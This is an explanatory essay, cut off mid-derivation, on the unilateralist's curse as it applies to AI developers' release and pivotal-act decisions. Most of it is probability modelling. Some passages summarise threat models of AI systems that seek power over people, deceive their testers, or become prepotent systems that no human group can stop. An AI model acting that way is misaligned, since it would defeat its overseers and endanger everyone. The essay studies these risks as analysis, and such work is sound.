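# Unilateral high-variance action by AI developers and the unilateralist's curse

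## What counts as a unilateral high-variance action by an AI developer?

AI developers are the companies, laboratories and state projects that train artificial-intelligence systems. A single developer can make some decisions that affect nearly everybody, such as whether to sell a powerful new system or publish it so that anyone can copy it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the "unilateralist's curse": a group tends to take an initiative too often when any member can take it alone, based on its own estimate of the common good. They had scientists, governments and newspapers in mind. To judge whether the idea also applies to AI developers, we first need to define the actions in question, which takes some probability and value theory.

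### Expected value and spread

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose a cautious plan yields either 40 or 60 units of some good, and a bold plan yields either 0 or 100, with equal probability in each case. Both plans have an expected value of 50, but the bold plan's outcomes lie further from it. Variance measures this spread as the average squared distance between the outcomes and the expected value. It is 100 for the cautious plan and 2,500 for the bold one. Because squared units are hard to picture, people usually take the square root, called the standard deviation, which is 10 for the cautious plan and 50 for the bold one.

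A high-variance action is one whose possible outcomes differ widely in value, such as a near-ideal future and a catastrophe. There is no agreed cut-off. Calling an action high-variance does not imply that it is good or bad, since its expected value can be higher or lower than that of the safe alternative.

Standard deviation also describes how widely people's estimates scatter. If their errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) and aren't biased in either direction, about 68 per cent of estimates fall within one standard deviation of the truth and about 95 per cent within two. This spread is different from the spread of outcomes, since people might agree on the exact odds of a gamble whose outcomes vary widely, or disagree sharply about one whose outcomes vary little. In practice the two probably go together, because when a possible disaster is large, a small disagreement about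 its chance makes a large difference to the estimated value.

### Linear, concave and bounded value

How far apart two outcomes are depends on how one counts value. On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources used well, so ten times the resources is ten times as good. On a concave view, each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before. On a bounded view, no future can be worth more than some fixed maximum. The table applies one example of each view to the same amounts, and the numbers are comparable only within a column.

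| Resources well used | Linear | Concave (square root) | Bounded (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 99 |

Suppose someone must choose between 10 units for certain and a one-in-five chance of 100 units, or nothing. On the linear view, the gamble is better, at 20 against 10. On the square-root view, the certain option is better, at 3.2 against 2. It is also better on the bounded view, by a wider margin of 50 against 18. With a one-in-two chance of winning, the gamble becomes better on the square-root view (5 against 3.2), but the certain option is still slightly better on the bounded view.

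The contrast becomes extreme at the scale of humanity's whole future. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it is to reach a near-best future, compares a guaranteed good society confined to our solar system with a gamble that has a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On a linear view of value, the gamble is vastly better, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Many people find that conclusion fanatical, which is one motive for thinking value has a ceiling.

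Whether a ceiling on value leads to caution depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the entire universe, which may hold a great many other civilisations, then humanity's share is tiny, and a curve is nearly straight over so small a range. Forethought concludes that such a view behaves like a linear one in practice. Only a fairly low ceiling on the difference humanity itself makes would lead someone to refuse the gamble.

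### Acting alone and taking large gambles

"Unilateral" describes who decides, and "high-variance" describes how widely the possible outcomes differ. Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative regardless of what the others do. The definition doesn't require anyone to be selfish. In their model, all members want what is best for everyone but disagree about what that is.

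An action can be unilateral or high-variance without being both. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes a sports team that plans a surprise party for its coach. Any player can give the secret away, and one does. This is unilateral but not high-variance, because the worst result is a spoiled party. In another of the paper's cases, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols into the air. Nineteen decide against it and the twentieth goes ahead, so the action is both unilateral and high-variance. If spraying required a majority vote, the gamble with the climate would be just as large, but no nation could take it alone.

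It also matters whether anyone can undo the action. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large stretches of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues hold that the curse is worse when an action is irreversible, but that a milder form remains when it is reversible, because people waste effort on reversing mistakes, harm can occur before anyone notices, and two sides may keep undoing each other's work.

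### The actions at issue

A pivotal act is a single action, usually carried out with advanced AI, that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. The usual example is ending all rival AI projects. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, deliberately keep the term narrow. Raising the chance of a good long-run outcome from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome, but it would not be pivotal, because the overall situation would remain much as before. Only a developer whose system was far more capable than everyone else's could carry out a pivotal act alone. The developer could hardly undo it, since an act that others could easily reverse would not be decisive. People have long disagreed about whether any developer should attempt one.

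Releasing a frontier system, one at or near the current limit of capability, is more ordinary, but it counts as a unilateral high-variance action when informed people disagree about how dangerous the system is. The developer usually keeps the system on its own servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore withdraw the system or, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, fix it for every user at once, but it cannot undo harm that has already happened.

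In the United States, at least, developers still seem to have the formal power to decide on such a release alone, but how freely they can use it is less clear than it was. *United States* (Tam), a lawyer's overview of the emerging rules, describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary, and the bills that would require evaluation before deployment have not become law. But *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports one case of official pressure to stagger a launch, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) goes further, calling the administration's unpublished framework a de facto licensing system.

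A developer cannot take back an open-weight release. A model's weights are the numerical parameters, set during training, that it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Anyone who has them can run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional", because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw weights it has already released. The developer also loses the ability to control access and monitor use. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who has saved the files can upload them again. The consequences cross borders, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

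Any developer that holds a model's weights can publish them, and so could a thief. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no known confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The report also placed the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a capability that one company withholds may reach the public through another fairly soon.

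Not every open-weight release is a high-variance action. Open weights let researchers without large budgets study the model, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that openness makes loss of control over AI more likely, and they attribute the added danger to misuse and accidents. For the largest models, they expect misuse to come mainly from well-resourced actors, since running and retraining such models takes a lot of computing power and skill. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, publishes open models, so it has an interest in the conclusion. A common way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. But a series of releases that each add an acceptable amount can together create a large risk that nobody decided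 to accept.

In the opposite case, one party blocks what the others favour. Bostrom and colleagues retell a Norse myth in which the god Baldr may leave the underworld if everything weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They treat blocking as formally the same problem, except that the most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome instead of the most optimistic one.

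Among AI developers, the nearest equivalent would be a slowdown that works only if everyone joins. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest, reports that several laboratory heads endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that developers don't need a coordinated one. His public disagreement would become a veto only if the plan could not work without Meta. A developer that merely holds back its own model doesn't block anything either, because its rivals remain free to go ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back models, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026). A party that blocks an agreement can usually relent later, so blocking is easier to undo than publishing weights, unless the chance to agree has passed.

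### How developers come to deploy a risky system

Two theoretical works from before ChatGPT analyse the decision to deploy. They concern hypothetical systems much more powerful than any that existed at the time, and neither examines what companies actually do.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks why anyone would deploy a system that would in fact seek power over people in ways its makers never intended. He says the decision depends on how safe the decision-makers believe the system is, and on what benefits and harms they expect if it is safe or if it is not. Their beliefs about safety depend on how much testing they have done, how good their tools are, their past experience of similar failures, and whether the system deceives its testers. Reasons to deploy include profit, power, prestige, the hope of curing diseases, and the wish to be first. Reasons not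 to deploy include legal and commercial penalties, fear for themselves and their families, and concern for everyone else. The decision-makers weigh all of this and compare deployment with alternatives, such as running more tests or scrapping the system.

One can write his scheme as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the system is safe, *A* the net value of deploying it if it is safe, and *M* the net value if it is not. Then

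expected value of deploying = *p* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *M*

Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 10, *M* is −100, and not deploying is worth 0. Deployment then breaks even when *p* is about 91 per cent. A developer that puts *p* at 95 per cent calculates an expected value of +4.5 and deploys. Another developer with the same values holds back because its estimate of safety is ten percentage points lower, at 85 per cent, which gives an expected value of −6.5.

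A developer may also deploy without misjudging safety, because much of the harm in *M* would fall on other people. Carlsmith compares this with carbon emissions, which mostly harm people other than the emitter. If a developer counts only a tenth of the harm, *M* shrinks to −10 and the break-even probability drops to 50 per cent. In its strict form, the unilateralist's curse concerns honest error among people who count the harm in full. Real developers may combine such error with self-interest, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which of the two led to a given launch.

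He also gives reasons to expect restraint. People would not fly if engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He worries about a system that behaves well enough to be attractive but is still unsafe. He expects the number of developers able to build such systems to grow, and their beliefs and motives to become more varied. Even if most are careful, some probably will not be. The argument is weaker if safety turns out to be easy, because it would then be easy even for careless developers.

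Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, start from the disaster and work back to the decision. They call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and if no group of humans could stop or reverse the change. A prepotent system is misaligned, in their usage, if humans could not survive it. They count a system as newly deployed at the moment it becomes prepotent, even if it has been in use for years, so the fateful step need not fall on a launch day. Their decision tree sorts every such disaster by asking these questions in order and stopping at the first yes:

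1. Did no single team bear the main responsibility for building the system? Then the cause is uncoordinated development.
2. Did the team fail to recognise that the system was, or would become, prepotent?
3. Did the team recognise its power but fail to see that it was, or would become, misaligned?
4. Did the deployment happen against the team's wishes, for example through an accident or a theft?
5. If none of these applies, the team deployed the system voluntarily.

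Unrecognised prepotence and unrecognised misalignment correspond to a mistaken *p* in the formula. A failed pivotal act could easily be a case of unrecognised misalignment. Critch and Krueger describe a team that knows how powerful its system is, intends to use it for some permanent good, and overestimates how well aligned it is. Voluntary deployment covers indifference and malice, which are faults of motive, but also confusion, where bad arguments persuade well-meaning people to deploy a system they would otherwise have held back. Accidents and thefts fall outside unilateral action by a developer because the developer does not decide to release the system, though someone did decide to build it and how well to guard it.

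Uncoordinated development least resembles one actor taking one large gamble. In one example, a group runs a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and around the same time a second group releases an open-source algorithm. The system finds the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Each group acted alone and may have judged its own step correctly given what it knew, but the danger came from the combination of the two steps, which neither group had the job of assessing.

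## Why do well-meaning actors who decide alone act too often?

Australia had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-1800s, although many people could have imported them. When Thomas Austin did so in 1859, he reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and might provide "a touch of home" along with some hunting. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as one of the clearer cases of unilateral action that turned out badly. Even if every other landowner had considered importing rabbits and decided against it, one person's misjudgement would have been enough to introduce them.

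The example is imperfect because Bostrom and colleagues don't report that anyone else considered the idea and rejected it, and because Austin wanted the hunting partly for himself. We also can't infer from one disaster how often to expect such mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues use a small mathematical model, in which nobody is selfish or careless, to show why such mistakes should be common.

### The model

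Suppose that *N* actors can each take the same initiative, with the same result whoever takes it. The initiative has a true value, *V\**, measured relative to not taking it. Nobody knows *V\**, so each actor forms an estimate, which equals *V\** plus a random error, *d*. The errors are independent, so knowing one actor's error doesn't help predict another's. They are also symmetric, so an overestimate is as likely as an underestimate of the same size. All the actors want what is best for everyone, and each goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

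Now take an initiative that would do net harm, so that *V\** is negative. An actor wrongly goes ahead if *V\** + *d* is above zero, which means that *d* must be greater than −*V\**. If *V\** is −1, for instance, the actor must overestimate by more than 1. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that an error is no greater than *x*. The rest follows in three steps:

1. One actor correctly holds back with probability *F*(−*V\**).
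2. Because the errors are independent, all *N* actors hold back with probability *F*(−*V\**) multiplied by itself *N* times, or *F*(−*V\**)^*N*.
3. At least one actor therefore goes ahead with probability *P* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**)^*N*.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate this risk for errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. When *V\** is −1, *F*(1) is about 0.841, so a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. Five equally careful actors all hold back with probability 0.841^5, or about 0.42, so at least one of them goes ahead about 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues say the chance passes 50 per cent with four actors, but the exact figure for four is 49.9 per cent, so it takes five.

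The table gives the chance that at least one actor goes ahead, for initiatives that are slightly, moderately and very harmful.

| Number of actors | *V\** = −0.5 | *V\** = −1 | *V\** = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 3 | 67% | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | over 99% | 97% | 37% |

In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier draft of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the chance that at least one actor goes ahead approaches certainty as the number of actors grows. Each actor's chance of holding back is below 1, and multiplying these chances together gives a number that shrinks towards zero as actors are added. The exception is when errors have a maximum size and the initiative is so bad that even the largest error couldn't make it look worthwhile. In that case nobody goes ahead, however many actors there are.

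The average loss is the harm multiplied by the chance that someone causes it. With five actors, it is 0.42 when *V\** is −0.5, 0.58 when it is −1 and 0.22 when it is −2. Under these assumptions, the curse does the most damage on average when initiatives are moderately harmful. Slightly harmful ones usually go ahead but do little damage, and few people mistake a very harmful one for a good one.

These values are in units of the standard deviation of the errors, so the probabilities depend on how large the harm is relative to the typical error. Suppose *V\** stays at −1 but the standard deviation doubles to 2 because the question is harder. A single actor now goes ahead 31 per cent of the time, and at least one of five does so 84 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation instead halves to 0.5, the figures fall to 2 and 11 per cent. Better evidence therefore reduces the problem even if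 the number of actors stays the same.

### Where the overestimate comes from

A group of unbiased people can still be biased toward acting. The errors of all five actors would average zero over many such decisions, but the actors who hold back don't affect the outcome, so their underestimates don't offset the others' overestimates. Only an actor with an estimate above zero acts, and when *V\** is −1, every such actor has overestimated by more than 1.

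Suppose an initiative is really worth −1 and actors' errors in valuing it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Actors go ahead only if their error is greater than 1. Such errors average about 1.53, so the actors who go ahead believe, on average, that the initiative is worth about +0.5. Their analysis may look sound to them, because an actor who correctly values a good initiative at +0.5 gets the same number.

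The actor who goes ahead also usually acts against the judgement of all the others. In the example with five actors, exactly one favours acting about 40 per cent of the time, and two or more favour it about 18 per cent of the time. So in about seven out of ten cases where anyone acts, it is a lone actor whom the other four would have overruled.

This problem is distinct from ordinary optimism. If people tend to overrate their own projects, even one person working alone will act too often, and adding more people makes the problem worse. In their draft, Bostrom and colleagues also consider people who lean towards caution. A fixed amount of extra caution helps, but it protects less as the group grows. Suppose every actor's estimate is on average 0.5 too low. A single actor then wrongly goes ahead 7 per cent of the time, at least one of five does so 29 per cent of the time, and at least one of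 ten does so about 50 per cent of the time.

### The winner's curse and Condorcet's jury theorem

Economists knew of a similar effect in auctions long before anyone applied it to altruists. Several bidders want an item that is worth about the same to each of them, but nobody knows exactly how much. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has probably paid too much. This is called the winner's curse, and it also occurs when the lowest bid wins. When builders compete for a contract, the lowest bid tends to come from whoever has most underestimated the costs, and that builder is likely to lose money.

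Bostrom and colleagues describe the winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse as having the same structure but differing in what the actors want and what they are deciding. A bidder wants a bargain for itself, while an actor in a unilateralist situation wants to do good for everyone. Auctions also nearly always have a winner, whereas an initiative goes ahead only if the highest estimate of its value is above zero. A bidder who overpays loses its own money, which is a good reason to bid lower next time. When a well-meaning actor makes the equivalent mistake, the loss is spread over everybody, and the actor may never feel most of it. Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding below their estimates, and actors who know about the unilateralist's curse could in principle make a similar adjustment.

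In contrast to the unilateralist's curse, the French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how groups can judge better than individuals when they vote on a question with a right answer. According to his jury theorem, if each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and the members judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right.

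Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse, in a sense, the obverse of this theorem, and the same five actors illustrate both. When *V\** is −1, each of them is right 84 per cent of the time. A majority of the five would wrongly favour the initiative only about 3 per cent of the time, and the average of their five estimates would be above zero only about 1 per cent of the time. Yet if any of them can act alone, the initiative goes ahead 58 per cent of the time. The actors have the same information and make the same errors in all three cases, but the first two outcomes depend on the middle of the group, while the third depends on its most optimistic member. Adding members makes the average more accurate but pushes the highest estimate further from the truth. On average, the highest of five estimates is 1.16 standard deviations too high, and the highest of twenty is about 1.87.

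### One actor with many plans

So far, each actor has considered a single initiative. Real organisations compare several plans and choose the one that looks best, which introduces a similar error inside a single organisation. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when decision analysts choose the option with the highest estimated value, it will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. An option usually looks best partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happens to be too high.

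Their simplest example has three options that are all worth zero, and the estimates of their values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The disappointment is smaller if one option is clearly better than the rest, because that option is then more likely to have the highest estimate without a favourable error. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a mistake in their simulation, which raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. In that case, the analyst still picks the best option 73 per cent of the time.

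Choosing the option that looks best may therefore be right even though its estimate is too high. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog by a co-author of a related paper, argues that the optimiser isn't making bad decisions but is too hopeful about what they will yield. If you have to pick one of three similar plans, and the estimates are equally reliable, the plan with the highest estimate is the best choice. The inflated estimate becomes a problem when you can also do nothing, because the value of doing nothing is zero by definition and contains no error. You are then comparing an inflated estimate with a number that isn't inflated.

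The two curses compound when several organisations each have several plans. Suppose five AI laboratories each consider three plans for a bold release, and every plan has a true value of −1. Each laboratory will judge at least one of its plans worthwhile 40 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent if it had only one plan. Together, the five laboratories have up to fifteen chances to make a mistake. If the errors in all fifteen estimates are independent, at least one harmful plan goes ahead about 93 per cent of the time.

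That figure is an upper limit, because the same staff probably assess all three of a laboratory's plans, and if they overrate one, they are likely to overrate the others. Some of the plans might also be good, in which case a wider search is more likely to find them. But the example shows that counting organisations can understate the number of chances for error.

An actor can also have more than one chance to act because it changes its mind over time. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, and realised that a chain reaction could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere could discover the same thing, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues.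 According to Bostrom et al., this set off the British atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he had come to think he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively.

Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak. By his own later account, though, he acted when his estimate was too high. The outbreak of war was new information that gave him reason to reconsider. But because a disclosure can't be taken back, a person needs to favour it only once to make it happen. If five actors each made two fully independent assessments of an initiative worth −1, instead of one, the chance that at least one of them went ahead would rise from 58 to 82 per cent.

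### Do the assumptions hold for AI developers?

Several of the model's assumptions may not hold for AI developers. Some failures weaken the curse, while others mean that developers face a different problem.

Real developers also have self-interested reasons to launch, and the curse doesn't explain a launch made purely for profit. But the 58 per cent would stay the same even if every developer cared only about the common good.

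The unilateralist's curse model assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. This is fairly reasonable for publishing a given set of model weights, since the files can do the same things whoever uploads them. It is less reasonable for running a powerful system, because a developer with good security and careful monitoring may cause less harm than a careless one. Developers' estimates could then differ without anyone being mistaken, because each is estimating the value of its own launch.

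The overestimate is smaller if developers' estimates differ partly because some developers would handle a launch better than others. Suppose that these real differences account for half the variance in the estimates, and error for the other half. The most optimistic of five developers would then be too optimistic by about 0.58 standard deviations on average, instead of the 1.16 expected if all the variance were error, because half of its lead over the average would be justified. But a developer can't simply assume that its own optimism is justified, because its belief that it would launch more safely than the others is also an estimate, and it has obvious motives to overrate itself.

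**Independent errors.** Developers' errors are probably correlated, because developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and often use similar tests. If a popular safety test misses a danger, they may all miss it. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means every developer makes the same error. At 0.5, half the variance of each developer's error comes from a source they all share. The table shows how correlation changes the example with five actors and a true value of −1.

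| Correlation between errors | At least one of five favours acting | A majority of the five favours acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

As the correlation between the five actors' errors rises, a harmful initiative becomes less likely to go ahead, because the actors increasingly behave like one. At a correlation of 1, the curse disappears, in the sense that acting alone is no worse than following the majority. But there is still a 16 per cent chance of a harmful mistake, which all the actors would make together. Following the majority no longer reduces that chance, as it did when the errors were independent and the majority was wrong only 3 per cent of the time.

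Disagreement is also weaker evidence that a lone actor is wrong when the people who disagree are likely to share the same errors. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online critique of the idea, gives the example of a country where 90 per cent of people belong to one religion and take their opinions on some topic from one guru. The other 10 per cent follow many different gurus and all think he is wrong. Although the minority has fewer people, it contains more independent judgements. Similarly, if four laboratories hold back because they all trust the same evaluation, a fifth that has run its own tests faces something closer to one opposing opinion than to four, though it may still be wrong.

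The model assumes that one actor's decision to go ahead settles the matter and produces the full value of the initiative, good or bad. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but points out that in practice institutions often stop a bad idea later, in which case a mistaken first step does little harm. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug by computer search should usually pass it on, even if the search also flags possible side effects, because drug development has many later stages for finding dangers. Similarly, a market economy gains from letting entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most people will often be right.

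Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, and he names three cases: very unlikely but extremely bad outcomes, poorly regulated fields, and new technologies. In 2016 he gave future AI, as opposed to the AI of that time, as an example of all three. He adds that there is little data on rare disasters, so people have to rely on theoretical models and end up with very different views of what to do. In Bostrom's model, this means the errors have a larger standard deviation, and doubling that standard deviation raised the chance of a wrong step from 58 to 84 per cent.

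His argument applies unevenly to AI developers. If a company keeps its model on its own servers, later checks can still limit the damage from a mistaken launch. After an open-weight release, any protection has to come from other people's defences.

### What if the initiative is good?

The examples so far have all involved harmful initiatives, which may make the problem look worse than it is. This objection has come up in debates about the AI race on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In a post there, *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) argued against building artificial general intelligence, which he defines roughly as AI that matches the smartest humans in essentially every field and works much faster and more cheaply. He describes the race to build it as a coordination problem, in which people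 may privately agree that the race is mad but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead.

In a separate forum discussion, one commenter argued that competition pushes developers to take more risk, and that differences of belief make this worse because the least worried developer sets the level of risk that the others then compete against. Another commenter replied that the unilateralist's curse mainly matters when a project's true value is negative, and that it usually helps good projects go ahead. This commenter thought that people who favour building advanced AI consider extinction less likely, or care more about the benefits, than most effective altruists do, which would be "not a real curse" but an ordinary disagreement about facts and values.

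Having more actors does make a good project less likely to be missed, as Bostrom and colleagues themselves point out. If *V\** is +1, a single actor wrongly holds back 16 per cent of the time, but five actors all hold back only about once in 10,000 times. The EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* entry includes the negative value in its definition, which describes altruistic people who can each bring about something harmful without knowing that it is harmful.

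But the actors don't know whether *V\** is positive or negative when they decide, so we need to judge the effect of adding actors over a mixture of good and bad initiatives. Suppose half are worth +1 and half are worth −1, and actors go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. With one actor, the average result is a gain of 0.34 per initiative. With five who can each act alone, it falls to 0.21. The extra actors carry out some good initiatives that a single actor would have missed, but they also carry out a larger number of bad ones.

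With these numbers, five independent deciders do better than one only if more than about 73 per cent of the initiatives are good. If the bad initiatives are worth −2, they are easier to recognise, and the break-even share drops to about 52 per cent. So someone who is confident that most bold steps in AI are good can welcome many independent developers without contradiction, but that confidence has to come from evidence about AI, not from the model.

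The commenter's contrast between a disagreement about facts and a real curse is less convincing, because ordinary disagreement about facts produces the curse. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, it arises when people estimate the same quantity, get different answers and are free to act on them, even without a trap or bad faith. If one developer puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent and another puts it at 20 per cent, at least one of them is badly wrong. The developer with the lower figure is more likely to go ahead, and may be the one that is right. The model implies only that, when the initiative is harmful, those who go ahead have underestimated the harm or overestimated the benefit.

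A disagreement about values is harder to fit into the model. Two developers might agree on every probability, but one might still go ahead because it cares more about curing diseases soon than about avoiding a small risk to future generations. If moral views can be mistaken, this could be another kind of error in estimating *V\**, and the same mathematics would apply. Otherwise, there is no single true value for the developers to misjudge, and the one that goes ahead may have made no mistake. Other people's objection would then be that it gambled with their future according to values they don't share.

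## Does the curse remain if the actors know about it?

In the basic model, each actor takes its own estimate at face value and doesn't consider why the others have held back. An actor that knows about the curse could do better, even without talking to the others. How much better depends on how detailed its evidence is and how much it knows about the other actors.

### Shrinking an estimate towards the prior

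Before studying a particular initiative, an actor usually has some idea of how initiatives of that kind turn out. Statisticians call this the prior. If the true values of such initiatives follow a normal distribution with mean *m*, and the actor's errors are normal too, the best guess after seeing an estimate lies between *m* and the estimate:

best guess = *m* + *k* × (estimate − *m*)

*k* = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

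This adjustment is usually called shrinkage. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the actor's errors also have variance 1, so that *k* is one half. An actor whose analysis gives +1 should then expect the initiative to be worth +0.5. If its errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, *k* falls to one fifth and the best guess falls to +0.2.

Shrinkage can change the decision when the prior is unfavourable. With a prior mean of −0.5 and *k* still at one half, an estimate of +0.4 shrinks to −0.05, and the actor should hold back. But with a prior mean of 0, shrinkage never makes a positive estimate negative. Everyone who would have gone ahead still does, though they expect less benefit, and the group launches as many harmful initiatives as before. To correct for the curse itself, an actor also has to take the rest of the group into account.

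### Supposing that one's own decision is decisive

An actor's choice about whether to take an initiative matters only if everyone else declines, because otherwise someone else will take it anyway. So the actor should estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that everyone else has declined, even without knowing whether they have. If the others are about as well informed, their refusal is evidence against the initiative.

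Experienced bidders can use the same reasoning to decide how far below their estimates to bid, an adjustment economists call bid shading. They bid what they would expect the item to be worth if they learned they had won.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this reasoning should make people. They assume that the true values of initiatives and the errors in people's estimates both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average initiative has a value of 0. Under these assumptions, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. With two actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, an estimate above 1.

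At these thresholds, an actor that assumes its decision is decisive is indifferent between acting and not acting. Suppose one of two actors has an estimate of exactly 0.54. Shrinkage alone lowers this to 0.27, and assuming that the other actor's estimate fell below 0.54 lowers it to zero. In a group of four, an estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, and assuming that the other three declined to act lowers it to zero. A lone actor would go ahead with half of all initiatives, but each of two actors should go ahead with about 35 per cent, and each of four with about 24 per cent.

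The same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.13 for five actors. The table shows what it does to the five-actor example.

| True value | At least one acts, threshold 0 | At least one acts, threshold 1.13 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 58% | 8% |
| −0.5 | 84% | 23% |
| +0.5 | over 99% | 78% |
| +1 | over 99% | 95% |

The higher threshold prevents most of the harmful launches but also some good ones, mainly those that are only slightly good. The benefit clearly outweighs the loss. If half of all initiatives are worth +1 and half are worth −1, five actors who ignore the curse gain 0.21 per initiative on average, less than the 0.34 that one actor would gain alone. With the threshold of 1.13, they gain about 0.43, so the extra actors improve the outcome once everyone requires stronger evidence.

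### When the evidence is only a yes or a no

Raising the threshold for acting works because the actors have graded estimates and can decline to act on marginal ones. An actor whose evidence only indicates "good" or "bad" can't do this, and the results in that case are much less encouraging.

An online post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, analyses such a case with a theory of jury voting that Feddersen and Pesendorfer published in 1998. It borrows a hypothetical example from Bostrom and colleagues, in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Any of them can publish the discovery, which might help defenders or help someone build a weapon. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, each scientist receives a private signal about which it is, and they all want the same outcome.

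Suppose there are three scientists, each of whose signals is right 75 per cent of the time, and each publishes if their own signal is favourable. One of them gets a favourable signal and assumes that her choice will decide whether publication happens, which means the other two had unfavourable signals. One of those cancels her own, leaving a single unfavourable signal and a 25 per cent chance that publication is good. She should therefore stay silent, even though her own signal was favourable and the others have told her nothing. With five scientists, the chance would be below 4 per cent.

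So if the others follow their own signals, she shouldn't follow hers. Everyone following their own signal is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

Everyone staying silent isn't an equilibrium either. If her colleagues would have kept quiet whatever they thought, she learns nothing from their silence. Given her own signal, there is still a 75 per cent chance that publication is good, so she should publish. But the others can reason the same way, which brings back the original problem.

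In the equilibrium the post derives, each scientist stays silent after an unfavourable signal and publishes with a certain probability after a favourable one. At that probability, publication is as likely to be good as bad given that her choice is decisive, so she is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. The probability is 70 per cent for three scientists and about 15 per cent for fifteen.

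| Number of scientists | Each publishes on a favourable signal | Someone publishes when it is harmful | Nobody publishes when it would be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 70% | 44% | 11% |
| 15 | 15% | 43% | 18% |
| Very many | close to 0% | 42% | 19% |

The last row follows from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many scientists publish when there are very many of them and each is very unlikely to do so. If *a* scientists publish on average, the chance that nobody does is e^(−*a*).

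1. Let *a* be the average number who publish when publication is harmful. Favourable signals are three times as common when it is good (75 per cent against 25), so the average is then 3*a*.
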